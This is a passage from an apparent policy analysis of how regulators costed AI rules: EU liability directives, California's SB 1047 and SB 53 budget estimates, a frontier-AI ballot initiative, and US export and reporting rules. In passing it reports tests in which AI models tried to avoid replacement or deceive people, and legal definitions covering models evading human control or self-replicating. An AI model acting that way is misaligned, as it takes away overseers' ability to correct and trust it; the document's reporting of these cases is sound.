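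The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) on product liability uses the same baseline as the companion assessment on AI liability. It considers the scope of the law and the burden of proof separately. The options for scope range from covering products with digital elements, to stand-alone software that affects safety, to all software and new types of damage. Officials also compared easing the burden of proof with reversing it, which would require the producer to disprove a defect, and they preferred easing it.

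To estimate the law's effects in monetary terms, officials looked at the value added of the industries covered and the number of legal cases and claims. They then estimated the benefits of strict liability and its insurance and legal costs. This method was more direct than the one for AI liability because officials could draw on nearly forty years of product liability claims. However, the directive potentially covers thousands of types of product, including medicines, so estimates for the whole law reveal little about AI.

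The European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board gave a positive opinion with reservations on the draft. ECIPE (2023), a paper from a Brussels think tank that favours free trade, argued that the Commission had not sufficiently accounted for its proposed changes, which would create legal uncertainty for businesses that sell technology. Harta and Mazzone took nearly the opposite view in *Product Liability*, a policy brief from the German think tank cep. They thought that calling software a product made the law clearer. Both could be right, because a developer would know that the directive applied to its software but not what a court would consider a defect in a system that keeps changing.

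### The Parliament's assessment and the withdrawal

The European Parliament's research service published its own assessment of the AI Liability Directive in September 2024. Philipp Hacker, the law professor who wrote it, found that the Commission had considered too few options and had cut short its cost-benefit analysis, especially of strict liability. He recommended that the directive also cover general-purpose AI, other "high-impact" systems and software, and discussed a mixture of fault-based and strict liability. He also proposed eventually replacing the directive with a regulation on software liability that applied directly in every member state.

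The point about general-purpose AI was strong because the Commission took its risk categories from the 2021 draft of the AI Act. Its proposed presumption against companies that broke the Act's rules therefore still focused on high-risk systems after the Act gained duties for general-purpose models.

None of these changes became law. In February 2025 the Commission announced in its yearly work programme that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive because it foresaw no agreement, and it formally withdrew it in October 2025. The revised Product Liability Directive became law in late 2024 and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

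The two directives were supposed to work together, but the EU never adopted the AI Liability Directive, which had estimated benefits of €500 million to €1.1 billion. Without it, a business harmed by AI, a victim of discrimination or someone suing the user of a system has to rely on national law and whatever help the national courts choose to give.

### Pricing a risk without estimating it

Liability has a large advantage over the rules in the earlier assessments because no official has to estimate the probability of a loss or think of a precaution against it. Suppose again that a precaution costs $100 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss by 0.02 percentage points. A company that would have to pay for the whole loss takes the precaution because it reduces the company's expected liability by $200 million a year. The company still has to estimate the probability, but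 it knows its systems better than a ministry does and pays for its mistakes.

This argument works better for strict liability than for the AI Liability Directive. In a fault-based case, a company that took reasonable care usually pays nothing, and a judge deciding what was reasonable has to consider how likely the harm was. The recitals in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* (2022) call liability without fault "the sole means" of sharing the risks of modern technology fairly. Yet even the product liability rules allow a defence for defects that science could not have discovered when the product went on sale. The Commission wanted to remove this defence where a defect became discoverable while the producer still controlled the product, for example through updates. The defence might still cover a dangerous capability that nobody could have found in time.

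A liability rule can set the right incentive without an official estimate of the probability of harm, but an analyst still needs that estimate to calculate the rule's net present value.

### When nobody can pay or sue

The incentive depends on how much the company expects to pay:

Expected payment = p × q × min(L, W)

Here p is the probability of the harm, q is the chance that the victims win, L is the loss, and W is the most that the company and its insurers can pay. The AI Liability Directive would have raised q. That is the right thing to change for ordinary accidents, because L is smaller than W, but W matters far more for a catastrophe.

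Suppose the company in the example can pay at most $50 billion. Even if the victims are certain to win, the precaution reduces its expected payment by only 0.0002 × $50 billion, or $10 million a year, so the company will not spend $100 million on it. The precaution would be worth taking only if the company had at least $500 billion to lose. Economists call a company in this position "judgment-proof". A start-up that is likely to go bankrupt anyway has even less incentive to take the precaution.

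The European Commission discusses insolvency, mostly as a problem for the victims of small companies, and notes that compulsory insurance would protect those victims. It also argues that insurance limits a company's costs to the yearly premium, but this is true only up to the policy's limit. Officials recognised that insurers manage their risk through exclusions and coverage limits, and that compulsory insurance would partly prevent this. They rejected strict liability for all AI partly because they doubted that insurers could cover it.

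Very large losses are difficult to insure even when everyone agrees on their probability. An insurer can cover a million drivers because only a small share of them crash at any one time. If thousands of businesses use the same AI model, one flaw could produce claims from all of them at once. The 1985 directive allowed member states to cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect, provided the cap was at least €70 million. The new directive drops this option, but ending it does not increase the amount producers are able to pay.

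Some harms also leave no one who can sue. After human extinction there would be no claimants or courts, and people who will never be born cannot claim for the loss of their future. Gradual damage to democracy may harm everyone without giving any one person a case. Product liability covers even less, since only individuals can claim, mainly for death, injury and damage to consumer property. If an AI system shut down a power grid, it would not cover much of the loss to businesses. The Commission concentrated instead on cases where a victim exists but cannot work out which company to sue.

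None of the headline estimates includes a catastrophic loss. The premium calculation is based on what ordinary businesses pay for standard insurance, so the result would be €16.1 million whether or not AI could kill a million people.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed a partial solution. Courts would award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, while the company still exists and can pay. This could make developers much more careful, provided that such accidents happen before a catastrophe does. But to set the damages, a court would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, and liability was supposed to spare officials from having to make that estimate.

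## State budget estimates for California's frontier AI bills

Two Californian bills on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, had catastrophic harm as their main subject, unlike the laws that officials in Brussels and London assessed. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Wiener's narrower follow-up bill, SB 53, passed in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Because the legislature wrote both bills, whereas an agency wrote the privacy rules, the bills' official cost figures are only fiscal estimates.

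### What the budget analysts count

A California bill first goes to policy committees, which debate its merits. If it would affect state spending or revenue, it must also pass the appropriations committee of each house. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), a policy committee, gave the fiscal effect of SB 1047 one line, "keyed fiscal", which means only that the bill had to go to the budget analysts.

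The analysts who estimate a bill's effect on the state budget ask state agencies what they would need to carry it out, then add any effect on fees or taxes. They also check whether cities and counties would have to spend money, since the state may have to reimburse them. They do not have to estimate what companies will spend on compliance or how much harm the bill will prevent. If a bill requires a developer to pay an auditor $1 million a year, the analysts leave out that expense and count only the time a state official spends reading the auditor's summary.

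Some effects on the budget are indirect. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) estimates that running a courtroom costs about $1,000 an hour. California does not fund its courts according to workload, so an extra case does not automatically raise spending, but it adds to the demand for more money, which the committee calls a "cost pressure".

The estimates are narrow in scope but can affect a bill's chances of passing. Bills above a cost threshold go onto a "suspense file", and the appropriations committees decide twice a year which of them may proceed. CapRadio's *California’s suspense file shapes legislative agenda for final weeks of session* (2024) describes the process as "somewhat opaque", because the committees can stop a bill without much public debate. Anna Caballero, who chaired the Senate committee, called the process "inexact" and said the committee had to look for less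 expensive bills and cost-reducing amendments during a budget deficit. The Assembly committee began its hearing on 15 August 2024 with 315 Senate bills on the file, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024). A safety bill could therefore fail because it costs the state a few million dollars, even if it would prevent a much larger loss.

### How SB 1047 lost its regulator

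The amendments to SB 1047 changed which agencies would do the work and who would pay for it.

| | April 2024 | June 2024 | Final bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight body | Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology | The Division, under a new Board of Frontier Models in the Government Operations Agency | The Board, without the Division |
| Who receives developers' compliance statements | The Division | The Division | The Attorney General |
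| CalCompute | The Department of Technology hires consultants to create it | Same as April | A consortium plans it, but only if a later budget provides the money |

The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) reviewed the April version. The Division would have written safety guidance, accredited outside auditors, published anonymised incident reports and advised the Attorney General on possible violations. These tasks require specialists, who may be hard for a state government to hire. CalCompute was a separate proposal for a public computing cluster for AI research.

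The June version let the Division charge developers fees to cover its reasonable costs. According to LegiScan's *Bill Text*, the fees would go into a special fund, and officials could spend the money only after the legislature approved the spending. An analyst would still count the Division's staff as a state cost, but the fees would offset it.

The Senate's appropriations committee voted 7–0 on 6 May to place the bill on its suspense file, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024), and later released it. The Assembly's committee released it in August with amendments that abolished the Division, moved some of its functions to the Government Operations Agency, and replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones.

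Abolishing the Division made the new bureaucracy smaller but did not necessarily save taxpayers money. Suppose the Division had employed 20 people at $250,000 each, and the Attorney General needed four more people at the same cost after the change. State spending would fall from $5 million to $1 million a year, but developers would have paid the $5 million through fees. The $1 million would probably come from the General Fund, which holds most of the state's tax revenue, so taxpayers would be worse off.

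CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) says the final bill made the CalCompute provisions "operative only upon an appropriation". Legislators commonly use this kind of condition to approve an expensive project, in this case a computing cluster, without committing money to it.

### Cost and the veto

State spending does not seem to have been a major reason for Newsom's veto. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations later quoted his objection that the bill "applies stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performs them, regardless of whether the system is used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) adds that he wanted rules that were based on empirical evidence and could adapt as the technology changed.

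SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Wiener's supporters saw this threshold as a way to spare small companies, whereas Newsom thought that a model's size was a poor guide to its danger. A full impact assessment could have compared a threshold based on training cost with one based on use, while a fiscal estimate would show only which version needed more state employees.

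### The estimate for SB 53

SB 53 requires large developers to report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers, and publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. It doesn't create a licensing body or a power to block releases. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations published its estimate in August 2025, when the bill still gave most of the oversight work to the Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs.

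| Part of the state | Work | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | Incident reports, investigations and enforcement | $1.1 million in 2025–26, then $2 million a year |
| Government Operations Agency | Planning CalCompute until January 2027 | $2.5 million in total |
| University of California | Running CalCompute, if it hosts the cluster | Unknown, potentially significant |
| Labor Commissioner | Enforcing whistleblower protections | Unknown, potentially significant |
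| Courts | Hearing cases | Depends on the number and length of cases |

The department planned to hire eight people and some outside consultants, which works out to $250,000 per position. The first-year figure is about half of the later ones, as expected for a law that starts halfway through the fiscal year. The department reported that it could not absorb the cost and would need new funding.

The largest single figure in the table is for planning a computing cluster, which has little to do with regulating AI companies. The Government Operations Agency could not give the committee a breakdown of this figure, and the analysts appear to have treated it cautiously, since their range runs from the high hundreds of thousands of dollars to the low millions. As with SB 1047, none of this spending happens unless a later budget includes it. There is no figure for building and running the cluster,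 which would probably cost far more than planning it. The sum of the table's figures would include a possible research subsidy and omit the companies' costs, so it would not measure the cost of AI safety regulation.

In September, legislators amended the bill to move incident reporting to the Office of Emergency Services and to have the Department of Technology recommend updates to the law's definitions. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses described these changes but repeated the August estimate, including the Department of Justice's cost of reviewing incident reports. The office gave no cost for the new work assigned to the other two agencies.

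The error is probably small in dollars. The governor's budget for 2026–27 proposed 1,914 positions for the Office of Emergency Services, according to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026), so even eight more employees would increase its staff by only 0.4 percent. But the episode shows that legislators don't need to give the cost estimate much attention once a bill has left the suspense file.

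After SB 53 became law, the Department of Justice asked for $4.3 million in one-time and ongoing funding to carry it out, according to Industry Insider's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs*. About $250,000 a year would go to consultants. The request is close to the department's original estimate if it covers two years, but more than twice that estimate if it covers only one, even though another agency now handles the incident reports.

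The September amendments also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. These changes matter a lot to companies, and the audits might have greatly improved safety. But an updated fiscal estimate would have shown only small savings for the state, such as from reviewing fewer audit summaries.

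State budget estimates can make a bill about ordinary software look more expensive than one about frontier AI, because agencies include their own costs as users of the software. The State Water Resources Control Board warned that AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions, might cover tools as simple as "excel workbooks", as StateScoop reported, and expected costs likely to reach millions of dollars a year. The State Controller's Office expected to spend more than $1 million a year on staff. SB 53 created no comparable cost because the state does not train frontier models. A legislator who ranked AI bills by their effect on the budget might therefore conclude that AB 1018 was the bigger undertaking, even though SB 53 covers systems that could help someone build a biological weapon.

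### The legal definitions of a catastrophe

Both bills define the harm they are meant to prevent. The SB 1047 definition below comes from the bill's June 2024 version, and the SB 53 definition comes from the September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk |
| Harm to people | "Mass casualties", with no number | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured |
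| Financial threshold | At least $500 million in damage | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property |
| Weapons | Use or creation of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties | Expert-level help with creating or releasing such a weapon |
| Autonomous conduct | Acts that would be serious or violent felonies if a human committed them | Cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight |
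| Other routes | Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; other harms of comparable severity | A model evading the control of its developer or user |

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers only harm from a single incident, while SB 1047 also covered a series of related cyberattacks. SB 53 excludes falls in share prices, harm from information that is already public in a similar form, and lawful activity by the federal government. It also requires that the risk be foreseeable and that the model contribute materially to the harm. A long campaign of small thefts by AI agents might therefore cost billions of dollars without meeting the definition.

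The thresholds are low compared with the disasters that motivated the bills. A train crash can seriously injure more than 50 people, and the law puts an event of that size in the same category as a pandemic that kills a billion. This grouping is reasonable for deciding what developers must look for but useless for estimating expected losses. An analyst who valued every catastrophe at $1 billion would ignore the worst cases, which may account for most of the expected harm.

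If the two SB 53 thresholds, 50 deaths and $1 billion in property damage, are equally serious, each death is worth $20 million, four times the illustrative $5 million used earlier. Legislators were almost certainly choosing round numbers, not valuing lives, and the first threshold also includes serious injuries. Anyone who wanted to put the harm in monetary terms could still have used these figures, but the budget analysts had no reason to.

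The bills differed far more in their requirements than in these definitions. SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which could have stopped a product worth billions of dollars. SB 53 mostly requires documents, including an explanation of how a developer handles such risks, and does not prescribe a safety standard. Comparing the bills' state staffing costs would hardly reveal this difference.

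### Extinction and legal secretaries

The policy committees took the largest risks seriously. In 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its analysis of SB 1047 with a letter from AI company employees, then called the bill a strong framework for dealing with "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". In July 2025 the committee warned that a frontier model could "design the next pandemic" (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

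The committee's more detailed September analysis of SB 53 described a classroom exercise at MIT in which students without specialist training used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. The committee also described tests in which AI models tried to avoid replacement or deceive people, and noted that experts disagreed considerably about the danger from rogue AI. This evidence does not show how likely a catastrophe is or how much SB 53 would reduce that likelihood. The MIT exercise, for example, did not test whether the students could make a pathogen.

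The Assembly Committee on Appropriations mentioned catastrophic risk in its summary of SB 53, but did not put bounds or a dollar value on it. The committee referred readers to the policy committees for discussion of future harm. Its cost estimate covered "eight staff positions (attorneys, analysts, IT specialists, and legal secretaries)".

The legislature asks neither the policy committee nor the appropriations committee to compare the harm a bill might prevent with its total cost. The policy committee has no figures, and the appropriations committee estimates only the cost to the state. This division of labour is still reasonable in some respects, because the state has to know how many people to hire and legislators can read the policy analysis alongside the budget. A full cost-benefit study might also add little for a disclosure law with a small regulator.

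Policy committees make claims about private costs, usually without numbers. The 2024 analysis called SB 1047's requirements "not onerous", partly because developers claimed to follow similar procedures already. Supporters of SB 53 argued, in a letter quoted by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, that its requirements were minimal compared with what large companies were doing voluntarily. If the requirements add little to what large companies already do, the law's immediate safety benefit is also small. Its main benefit, which could be large, would come from stopping companies from abandoning those practices later and revealing which companies do not follow them.

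The August estimate excludes even the money that the state itself might save if SB 53 helped prevent a catastrophe. California would have to pay for emergency services and medical care after such an event, and it would lose tax revenue. If an event at the law's $1 billion threshold cost the state $100 million, that would equal fifty years of the Department of Justice's estimated spending on the law.

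### The ballot measure

Californians can also propose laws directly, and the state must then publish a fiscal estimate for voters. In a joint letter in January 2026, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the legislature's nonpartisan budget adviser, and the Department of Finance reviewed a proposed initiative on frontier AI. The initiative goes much further than SB 53. It would create a seven-member California AI Safety Commission to register frontier companies, certify their plans for preventing harm and, in limited circumstances, delay increases in their systems' capabilities. The commission could issue emergency orders and impose fines of up to 20 percent of a company's California revenue. Some deliberate violations would be felonies, punishable by two to six years in prison.

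The Legislative Analyst's Office expects the measure to cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, roughly ten or more times the Department of Justice's estimate for SB 53. Registration fees, annual assessments and penalties would generally cover this. The commission could borrow up to $10 million from the state to get started and would have to repay it with interest.

The main annual assessment is at most 0.5 percent of a company's California revenue, so the amount available depends on how much revenue the regulated companies earn there:

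Revenue needed = annual cost / 0.5%

$20 million / 0.5% = $4 billion

$50 million / 0.5% = $10 billion

The measure also allows assessments based on research spending in some cases, which would reduce the revenue needed. The fees determine only who pays, so the measure would still cost money even if its net cost to the state were zero.

Delays could cost companies much more than fees would. A three-month delay by the commission would postpone $250 million in revenue for a model that would have earned $1 billion a year. The fiscal estimate would include only the resulting change in the company's taxes.

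The Legislative Analyst's Office mentions taxes, which the SB 53 estimate leaves out. It says that companies might change their research or investment in California, which would affect state and local revenue if it changed their profits or employment. The office calls this effect uncertain and gives no figure. Lost revenue could easily exceed the commission's budget. A study that CalChamber (2024) published against SB 1047 attributes about $1.86 billion in state income tax in 2023 to a single AI-related industry, and losing 1 percent of that would cost the state $18.6 million a year. Estimating whether companies would leave is much harder than estimating the salaries of the commission's staff. The office's letter does not consider how much revenue the state would lose in the catastrophe that the commission is supposed to prevent.

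## Paperwork estimates in US federal rules on AI reporting and chip exports

Between January 2024 and January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Department of Commerce agency that runs export controls, issued two proposals and one binding rule on advanced AI. In two of them, the Bureau warned that AI could help people make biological weapons, but the only burden it estimated was the hours companies would spend on forms, whereas California's budget analysts had counted salaries.

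### 5,000 hours a year

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to collect information from developers of the most powerful models. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule for doing so (Federal Register, 2024). A company would have to notify the Bureau every quarter if it trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, acquired a very large computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months.

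A cluster was large enough if it could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, it would reach the threshold for models in under two weeks:

10^26 / 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

Real training runs achieve only part of a cluster's theoretical speed, so a month is more realistic. The two thresholds would therefore have covered many of the same companies.

After each notification, the Bureau would send questions about the company's training runs, its protection against cyberattacks, and who held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training). It would also ask for the results of red-team tests, in which people look for flaws and dangerous capabilities. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify one. If the company later had nothing to report, it would have to confirm this for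 seven quarters in a row.

The Bureau estimated that all of this would take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. It thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, but it gave no breakdown of the hours and no cost in dollars. With 15 companies, the estimate implies:

5,000 hours / 15 ≈ 333 hours per company a year, or 83 hours a quarter

At the illustrative rate of $100 an hour used earlier, the total is $500,000 a year, or about $33,000 per company. The cost per company is roughly 0.03 percent of SB 1047's $100 million threshold for training costs. Even if lawyers did all the work at $500 an hour, the total would be $2.5 million a year.

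The number of companies is the less reliable input. The low end was zero because the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" at the time, but the Bureau expected more companies to cross it. If 50 companies each spent 333 hours a year, the total would be almost 17,000 hours. But the Bureau also planned to update the thresholds, which could limit how many companies cross them.

The burden estimate is probably a fair guide to this proposal's direct cost, because companies would have to report the results of tests they had run but would not have to run new ones. The number of hours is uncertain because the Bureau would write its detailed questions only after a company had notified it, although it had already sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024.

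The estimate leaves out two indirect harms that could matter more than the paperwork. The Bureau called the information "extremely sensitive", and anyone who stole it could learn how companies protect their models. A company might also test less for dangerous capabilities if it had to tell the government what it found.

### The defence purpose

The Bureau relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information on whether American industry can support national defence. Most of the Bureau's stated reasons are therefore military. Makers of aircraft, satellites and security software were starting to use AI, so officials wanted to know which models were under development, whether they were reliable enough for equipment that can kill people when it fails, and whether an enemy could disable them.

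The last reason was that foreign adversaries or other groups might use the models to develop weapons. The Bureau wanted test results on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and "self-replication or propagation". Its definition of the models also included the ability to evade human control through deception. Several of these dangers could become catastrophic, so the proposal belongs in the "named" category.

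The benefit would have been hard to value even with good estimates of these dangers. A report prevents harm only if officials learn something from it that they would otherwise have missed and respond in time. The proposal did not let the Bureau block a dangerous model, though officials said they could use the information to decide on countermeasures or safeguards against theft.

### Half an hour for a chip licence

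The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published a week before Biden left office, was far more ambitious. It introduced a licence requirement for exports of advanced AI chips to any country. For the first time, it also controlled the unpublished weights of the most advanced models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations.

Much of the rule's effect depended on its exceptions. Companies based in 18 close allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. The strict existing rules for China and other arms-embargoed countries did not change. Buyers elsewhere could get small quantities easily and larger ones up to a national limit. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*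 (2025), that limit was equivalent to 50,000 advanced chips per country, or up to 100,000 if the government signed an agreement with the United States. Data centre companies that passed security checks could buy more.

For the paperwork, the Bureau expected 800 extra submissions. It listed existing time estimates for four kinds of record, of which the main two were 29.6 minutes for a licence application and an average of 1.5 hours for a submission under a licence exception. It did not divide the 800 between them, but the possible range is narrow:

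All licence applications: 800 × 29.6 minutes ≈ 395 hours

All exception submissions: 800 × 1.5 hours = 1,200 hours

The other two records take a few minutes each and barely change the result. At $100 an hour, the paperwork for a worldwide licensing system would cost between about $40,000 and $120,000. It would take at most a quarter of the hours estimated in the proposal on AI reporting, which covered no more than 15 companies at first.

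The times come from forms that the Bureau of Industry and Security already used for other exports. In an earlier request to the White House budget office, *Simple Network Application Process and Multipurpose Application Form*, the Bureau had sought emergency approval to add notifications about less powerful chips to the same application system. Half an hour may be enough for a routine shipment, but it seems much too short for a data centre company that has to describe its security, list its customers and calculate the computing power of its order.

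Even a perfect estimate of the paperwork time would exclude most of the compliance cost. A data centre company seeking approved status would have had to remove certain chips and networking equipment made by Chinese firms, meet physical and computer security standards, and report its chips twice a year. An approved American company could have placed no more than half of its AI computing power outside the United States, and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside the group of close allies. Some companies would therefore have had to build data centres in more expensive places.

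### Lost chip sales

The regulatory section of the Diffusion rule contains no estimate of lost sales. National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) reported that many in the US technology industry had warned of disruption and harm to American companies. A simple example shows how large the missing cost could be. Suppose buyers in one country want 10,000 chips more than the limit allows, at $30,000 each:

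10,000 × $30,000 = $300 million in blocked sales

This is 2,500 times the high estimate for the paperwork. The loss to society could be much smaller, though. If the manufacturer cannot make enough chips to meet demand, it will sell the same 10,000 chips to someone else, perhaps at the same price, and lose almost nothing. The foreign buyers would still lose whatever they would have gained from using the chips.

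If there are chips to spare, the manufacturer loses the profit, which might be half of the $300 million. The buyers may then turn to a Chinese supplier. If they do, the United States loses the sale and much of the security benefit, because the buyers still get computing power, outside American control. An analyst would need to estimate how many buyers would switch before calculating either the cost or the benefit.

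The Bureau addressed economic harm through the rule's design. It delayed compliance by four months, exempted small orders, and argued that the focus on the most advanced AI would let most trade continue "largely unimpeded". That argument may have been correct, but the Bureau gave no figures to support it.

### The security argument

The Bureau reasoned about benefits more carefully than its paperwork figures suggest. Training the most advanced models takes large clusters of chips, and leading developers were multiplying the computing power they used every year. Limiting who could build such clusters would therefore limit who could train the models. The Bureau wanted a worldwide licence requirement because Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in other countries. Model weights were an even greater concern because a thief could instantly copy them to anywhere in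 the world.

Officials cited intelligence assessments that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. They noted that AI could also cause harm without malicious intent. They hoped that if the technology spread in stages, they would have time to understand each generation of models and develop protections before the weights and the largest clusters spread worldwide.

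The Bureau did consider the baseline for model weights. It exempted any closed model less capable than the best model with public weights, because an adversary would have no reason to steal a model worse than one it could download for free. It also left public weights uncontrolled because it judged that the benefits of publishing them currently outweighed the risks, though it did not quantify either.

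As in the reporting proposal, officials named the harms without giving a probability, a loss or a limit. They also did not estimate how long the rule would delay an adversary, which matters because three years might allow time for better defences but three months might achieve very little.

### Which analyses the law required

The reporting proposal and the Diffusion rule did not face quite the same requirements.

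| Requirement | Reporting proposal | Diffusion rule |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork Reduction Act | 5,000 hours a year | 800 extra submissions |
| Public comment before the rule takes effect | Yes | Exempt |
| Small business analysis | None, because officials certified that the effect on small firms would not be significant | None, because the rule was exempt from prior comment |
| Executive Order 12866 | Applied; a "significant" rule | Applied; a "significant" rule |

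The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires an agency to publish a proposal and consider comments before it makes a rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the Diffusion rule without these steps, relying on an exemption for export controls in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 rather than the Administrative Procedure Act's general exception for military and foreign affairs functions. It still invited comments after issuing the rule. The exemption also meant that the bureau did not have to analyse the rule's effects on small businesses, because that analysis is required only when an agency has to publish a proposal first.

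Executive Order 12866 was the only requirement in the table that could have led to a full comparison of costs and benefits. It has its own exception for military and foreign affairs rules, but this does not cover exports of non-defence goods, and the Bureau accepted that the order applied. The order requires some assessment of costs and benefits for any significant rule, but a detailed one was mandatory only for rules above its threshold, which was then $200 million a year. A rule can also be significant for other reasons, such as raising new policy questions, and the Bureau did not say which reason applied.

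The Diffusion rule very probably passed the $200 million threshold, since one blocked order of the size in the example would be enough. But companies cannot sue to enforce the executive order, so if the White House wants a rule quickly and its budget office accepts a thin analysis, nobody outside the administration can force a better one. The Paperwork Reduction Act still applies, so the only official estimate for a rule about weapons of mass destruction can be the time needed to fill in forms.

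### Customer checks by cloud providers

In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed the third rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It would require US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report when one trains a large AI model that could assist cyberattacks. This rule went through a more ordinary process than the other two, so the Bureau published a fuller analysis of its costs.

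This proposal needed one because its costs depend on the number of customers, and not all the companies it covered were very large. A provider that spent ten minutes checking each of 100,000 foreign customers would need almost 17,000 hours, more than three times the Bureau's estimate for all companies combined in the AI reporting proposal.

Most of the criticism was about whether the checks would work. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from a think tank that promotes technological innovation, supported the goal but called the proposed solutions ineffective. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, argued that the rule would harm customers' privacy and ultimately national security.

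Feldgoise and Dohmen, two researchers at Georgetown University, were more positive in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*. They called customer identification an important step but wanted the Bureau to hold back the AI monitoring provisions until allies agreed to adopt matching rules. This seems like good advice. If a customer can avoid the reports by renting computers in another country, the American provider loses business and the US government learns nothing. More precise estimates of the time needed for identity checks would not show how many customers would leave.

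### Speed, secrecy and missing probabilities

Officials have three plausible reasons for keeping the analysis of a security rule short. Buyers who expect a chip control can stockpile chips before it takes effect. Intelligence agencies may be unable to publish what they know about an adversary without revealing how they learned it. And nobody has a credible estimate of how likely an AI-assisted attack that kills large numbers of people is, or of how much a limit on chips would reduce that likelihood.

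The need for speed is a weak justification for issuing the Diffusion rule without an estimate of lost sales. The Bureau had studied the policy with other agencies for about a year, and companies then had four months before they had to comply. The Bureau dealt with stockpiling separately, by counting shipments against national limits from the day the rule took effect.

Secrecy explains why the Bureau might not publish estimates of harm, but chip sales are commercial information, much of which manufacturers already report to investors. The lack of probabilities seriously hinders valuing the benefits, but the Bureau does not need them to estimate the cost of moving a data centre or losing an order.

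Without those costs, readers cannot tell whether the rule is worth having, or even whether a different version would be better. National limits of 25,000 and 100,000 chips could require similar numbers of forms, and so have similar burden estimates, but have very different effects on sales and on who can train an advanced model. Executive Order 12866 directs agencies to compare alternatives for this reason.

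The objection is much weaker for the reporting proposal, because if the whole burden is around $500,000 a year, a detailed cost study could easily cost more than it is worth. It would have been more useful to ask whether officials would use the reports.

### What happened to the rules

The Bureau did not finalise either proposal before Biden left office. President Trump revoked Order 14110 on his first day, removing the instruction behind the reporting proposal. Three days later he signed the order *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which told agencies to review what they had done under Order 14110. AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists the reporting proposal (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*) as never enacted or finalised.

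The Diffusion rule lasted four months. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. It also promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The paperwork figures were little help in judging whether dropping the rule was a good decision.

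By October 2025 the same department was trying to increase AI exports. The International Trade Administration (2025) asked for comments on the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies would offer foreign customers complete packages of American AI technology. An assessment of that programme would have to count extra sales as the benefit and a greater risk of theft or diversion as the cost, the reverse of the entries for the Diffusion rule.

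The closest thing to a successor to the reporting proposal is in Trump's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which directs the head of the Federal Communications Commission to begin considering a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. If the standard replaced stronger state requirements, it could save companies money but also reduce safety, so an assessment would have to use those state laws as its baseline.

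Congress could instead write a reporting requirement into law. Besides its budget estimate, the Congressional Budget Office would then usually say whether the direct cost to private companies exceeded a threshold in the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act, which was $100 million a year in 1996 and has since been adjusted for inflation. But the act excludes provisions necessary for national security, so if legislators justified the requirement on the same defence grounds as the 2024 proposal, companies' costs could again go without an official estimate.

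## EU duties for general-purpose AI, adopted without their own assessment

The Commission's 2021 impact assessment did not cover the EU's duties for general-purpose AI models, and no EU institution appears to have separately assessed their costs or benefits before they became law. In 2024, after the EU had adopted these duties, the US Commerce Department proposed a much less demanding reporting rule for similar models, and it at least estimated the hours that developers would spend on paperwork.

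### How the duties entered the Act

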